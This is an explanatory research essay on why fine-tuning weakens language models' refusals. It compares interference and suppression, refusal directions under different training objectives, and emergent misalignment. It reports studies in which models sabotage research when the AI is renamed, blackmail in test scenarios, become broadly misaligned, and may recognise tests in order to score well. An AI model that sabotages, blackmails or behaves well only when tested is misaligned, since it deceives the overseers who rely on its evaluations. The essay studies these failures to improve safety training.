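Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. One explanation is that this is ordinary forgetting. A model learns to refuse by gradient descent, in the same weights that store its other skills, so training on a new task can damage refusal by moving those weights in another direction. The remedies are also similar. Developers mix safety examples into new training for the same reason that they replay old data. SafeGrad, a method from 2025, removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety, much as gradient projection does for old tasks.

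The direct evidence offered for this is a toy experiment. A small transformer learned an ordinary skill and a refusal behaviour, and was then trained on an unrelated task. In three runs, it stopped refusing after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. The gap between its scores for refusing and complying shrank much more regularly, halving every 40 to 150 steps, so refusal was weakening long before the model's answers changed.

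Interference would produce that pattern, but suppression could too. A shrinking gap between two output scores is weak evidence that the features behind refusal have degraded. The experiment did not test how quickly refusal could be relearned, or whether it would survive if the conflicting part of each update were removed. In one control, a new task with a separate vocabulary should have interfered less. It spared refusal in two of three runs but damaged the ordinary skill just as fast, which fits the argument badly.

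A measurement made with SafeGrad is a further problem for the argument. The gradients for a new task and for safety had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so to first order, training on one should hardly affect the other. The argument could still hold, because an average can hide conflict in the few directions where safety is most sensitive. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also proves that, under certain conditions, training can curve into those directions later. For full-sized models, the argument is plausible but largely untested.

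It also covers only the loss of good behaviour. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. The model then seems to generalise a new behaviour as well as lose an old one. Pretraining on documents about aligned AIs gave no protection in tests by Tice and colleagues, where all four versions of the model became broadly misaligned after such training.

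RL on good behaviour may protect better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and caution, then trained it to give bad medical advice. The model still learned to give bad advice, but its broader behaviour worsened less than that of a model without the RL. Its scores fell by 0.31 and 0.21 on two health tests, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 for the other model, and by 0.07 to 0.16 on three broader alignment tests, compared with 0.27 to 0.46. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RL might have had the same effect, because the comparison model had received no RL at all.

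### How the training objective changes refusal

If later training erodes refusal through shared weights, the damage should depend on where and how the model represents refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) show that both vary with the training objective. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

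They estimated a refusal direction for each layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, using the same subtraction of averages as Galichin and colleagues. To make layers comparable, they divided each direction by the average length of its layer's activations. A longer direction then means the layer separates the two kinds of prompt more strongly.

In all three models, each training objective produced a direction that differed from the original model's and from those produced by the other objectives. The SFT and ORPO directions were the most similar. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72. Training with reasoning produced a more distinct direction. In Llama and Qwen, its refusal signal grew gradually through the layers, while the signal from SFT and ORPO peaked in the middle layers. This may be partly because a model that reasons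 first has less need to settle on refusal as soon as it has read the prompt.

The components that most influenced refusal also varied with the training objective. The researchers copied activations between harmful and harmless prompts to see which parts of the model changed its tendency to refuse. In Llama, the largest effect came from one attention head after SFT and from a late feed-forward block after training with reasoning. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effect under all three objectives, so the original model also influences which components are involved.

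Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the concept of harm comes from pretraining, because copying activations usually affected refusal from the first layer. This would fit the idea that post-training mostly connects existing concepts to a new behaviour. The earlier finding that Gemma's refusal depends partly on features from its base model would also fit that idea. But the first layer largely reflects the words of the prompt, so an effect there is weak evidence that the concept was inherited.

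The comparison also lacks a baseline of two SFT runs that differ only in their random seed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in directions comes from the objective. The training data differed somewhat too, since ORPO used another set of prompts and the reasoning method used longer answers. The researchers did not fine-tune the finished models further, so it remains unknown which kind of refusal lasts longest.

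### Erased or suppressed

A disposition that training has only suppressed should return when its link to behaviour is restored, while an erased one would have to be learned again. The simplest way to test for suppression is to change the situation without changing the weights. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage research, and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI was not called Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character and left other tendencies from pretraining in place. The researchers think models fall back on these tendencies wherever safety training has gaps.

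Retraining is a second test, but it needs a control. If a well-behaved model starts behaving badly after training on a few harmful examples, it may have had the bad disposition all along, or the examples may have taught it quickly. In the emergent misalignment results, the version pretrained with little writing about AI also became misaligned, so a rapid change doesn't prove that an old disposition has resurfaced. A fair test would compare how quickly the behaviour appears in models that had it before and models that didn't, with both groups showing it equally often before retraining.

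The most direct test is to find the stored disposition inside the model and reconnect it, as deleting a few neurons did for the letter-counting model. For the charter, this would mean finding and reversing the change that the 164 fine-tuning examples made, then checking whether the model followed the rules again, including rules that none of those examples had shown. If it did, the disposition had been suppressed, but if it could recite the rules and still failed to apply them, it may only ever have learned them as facts.

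Good behaviour after training cannot replace these tests, because suppression and erasure both produce it. Ordinary conversation did not distinguish the model that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time from the one that followed it 13 per cent of the time. Training on the test situations makes good behaviour even weaker evidence. After training on invented dilemmas resembling the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. OpenAI also raises the possibility that training on documents about alignment makes models better at recognising a test. Such a model could score well without behaving differently elsewhere.
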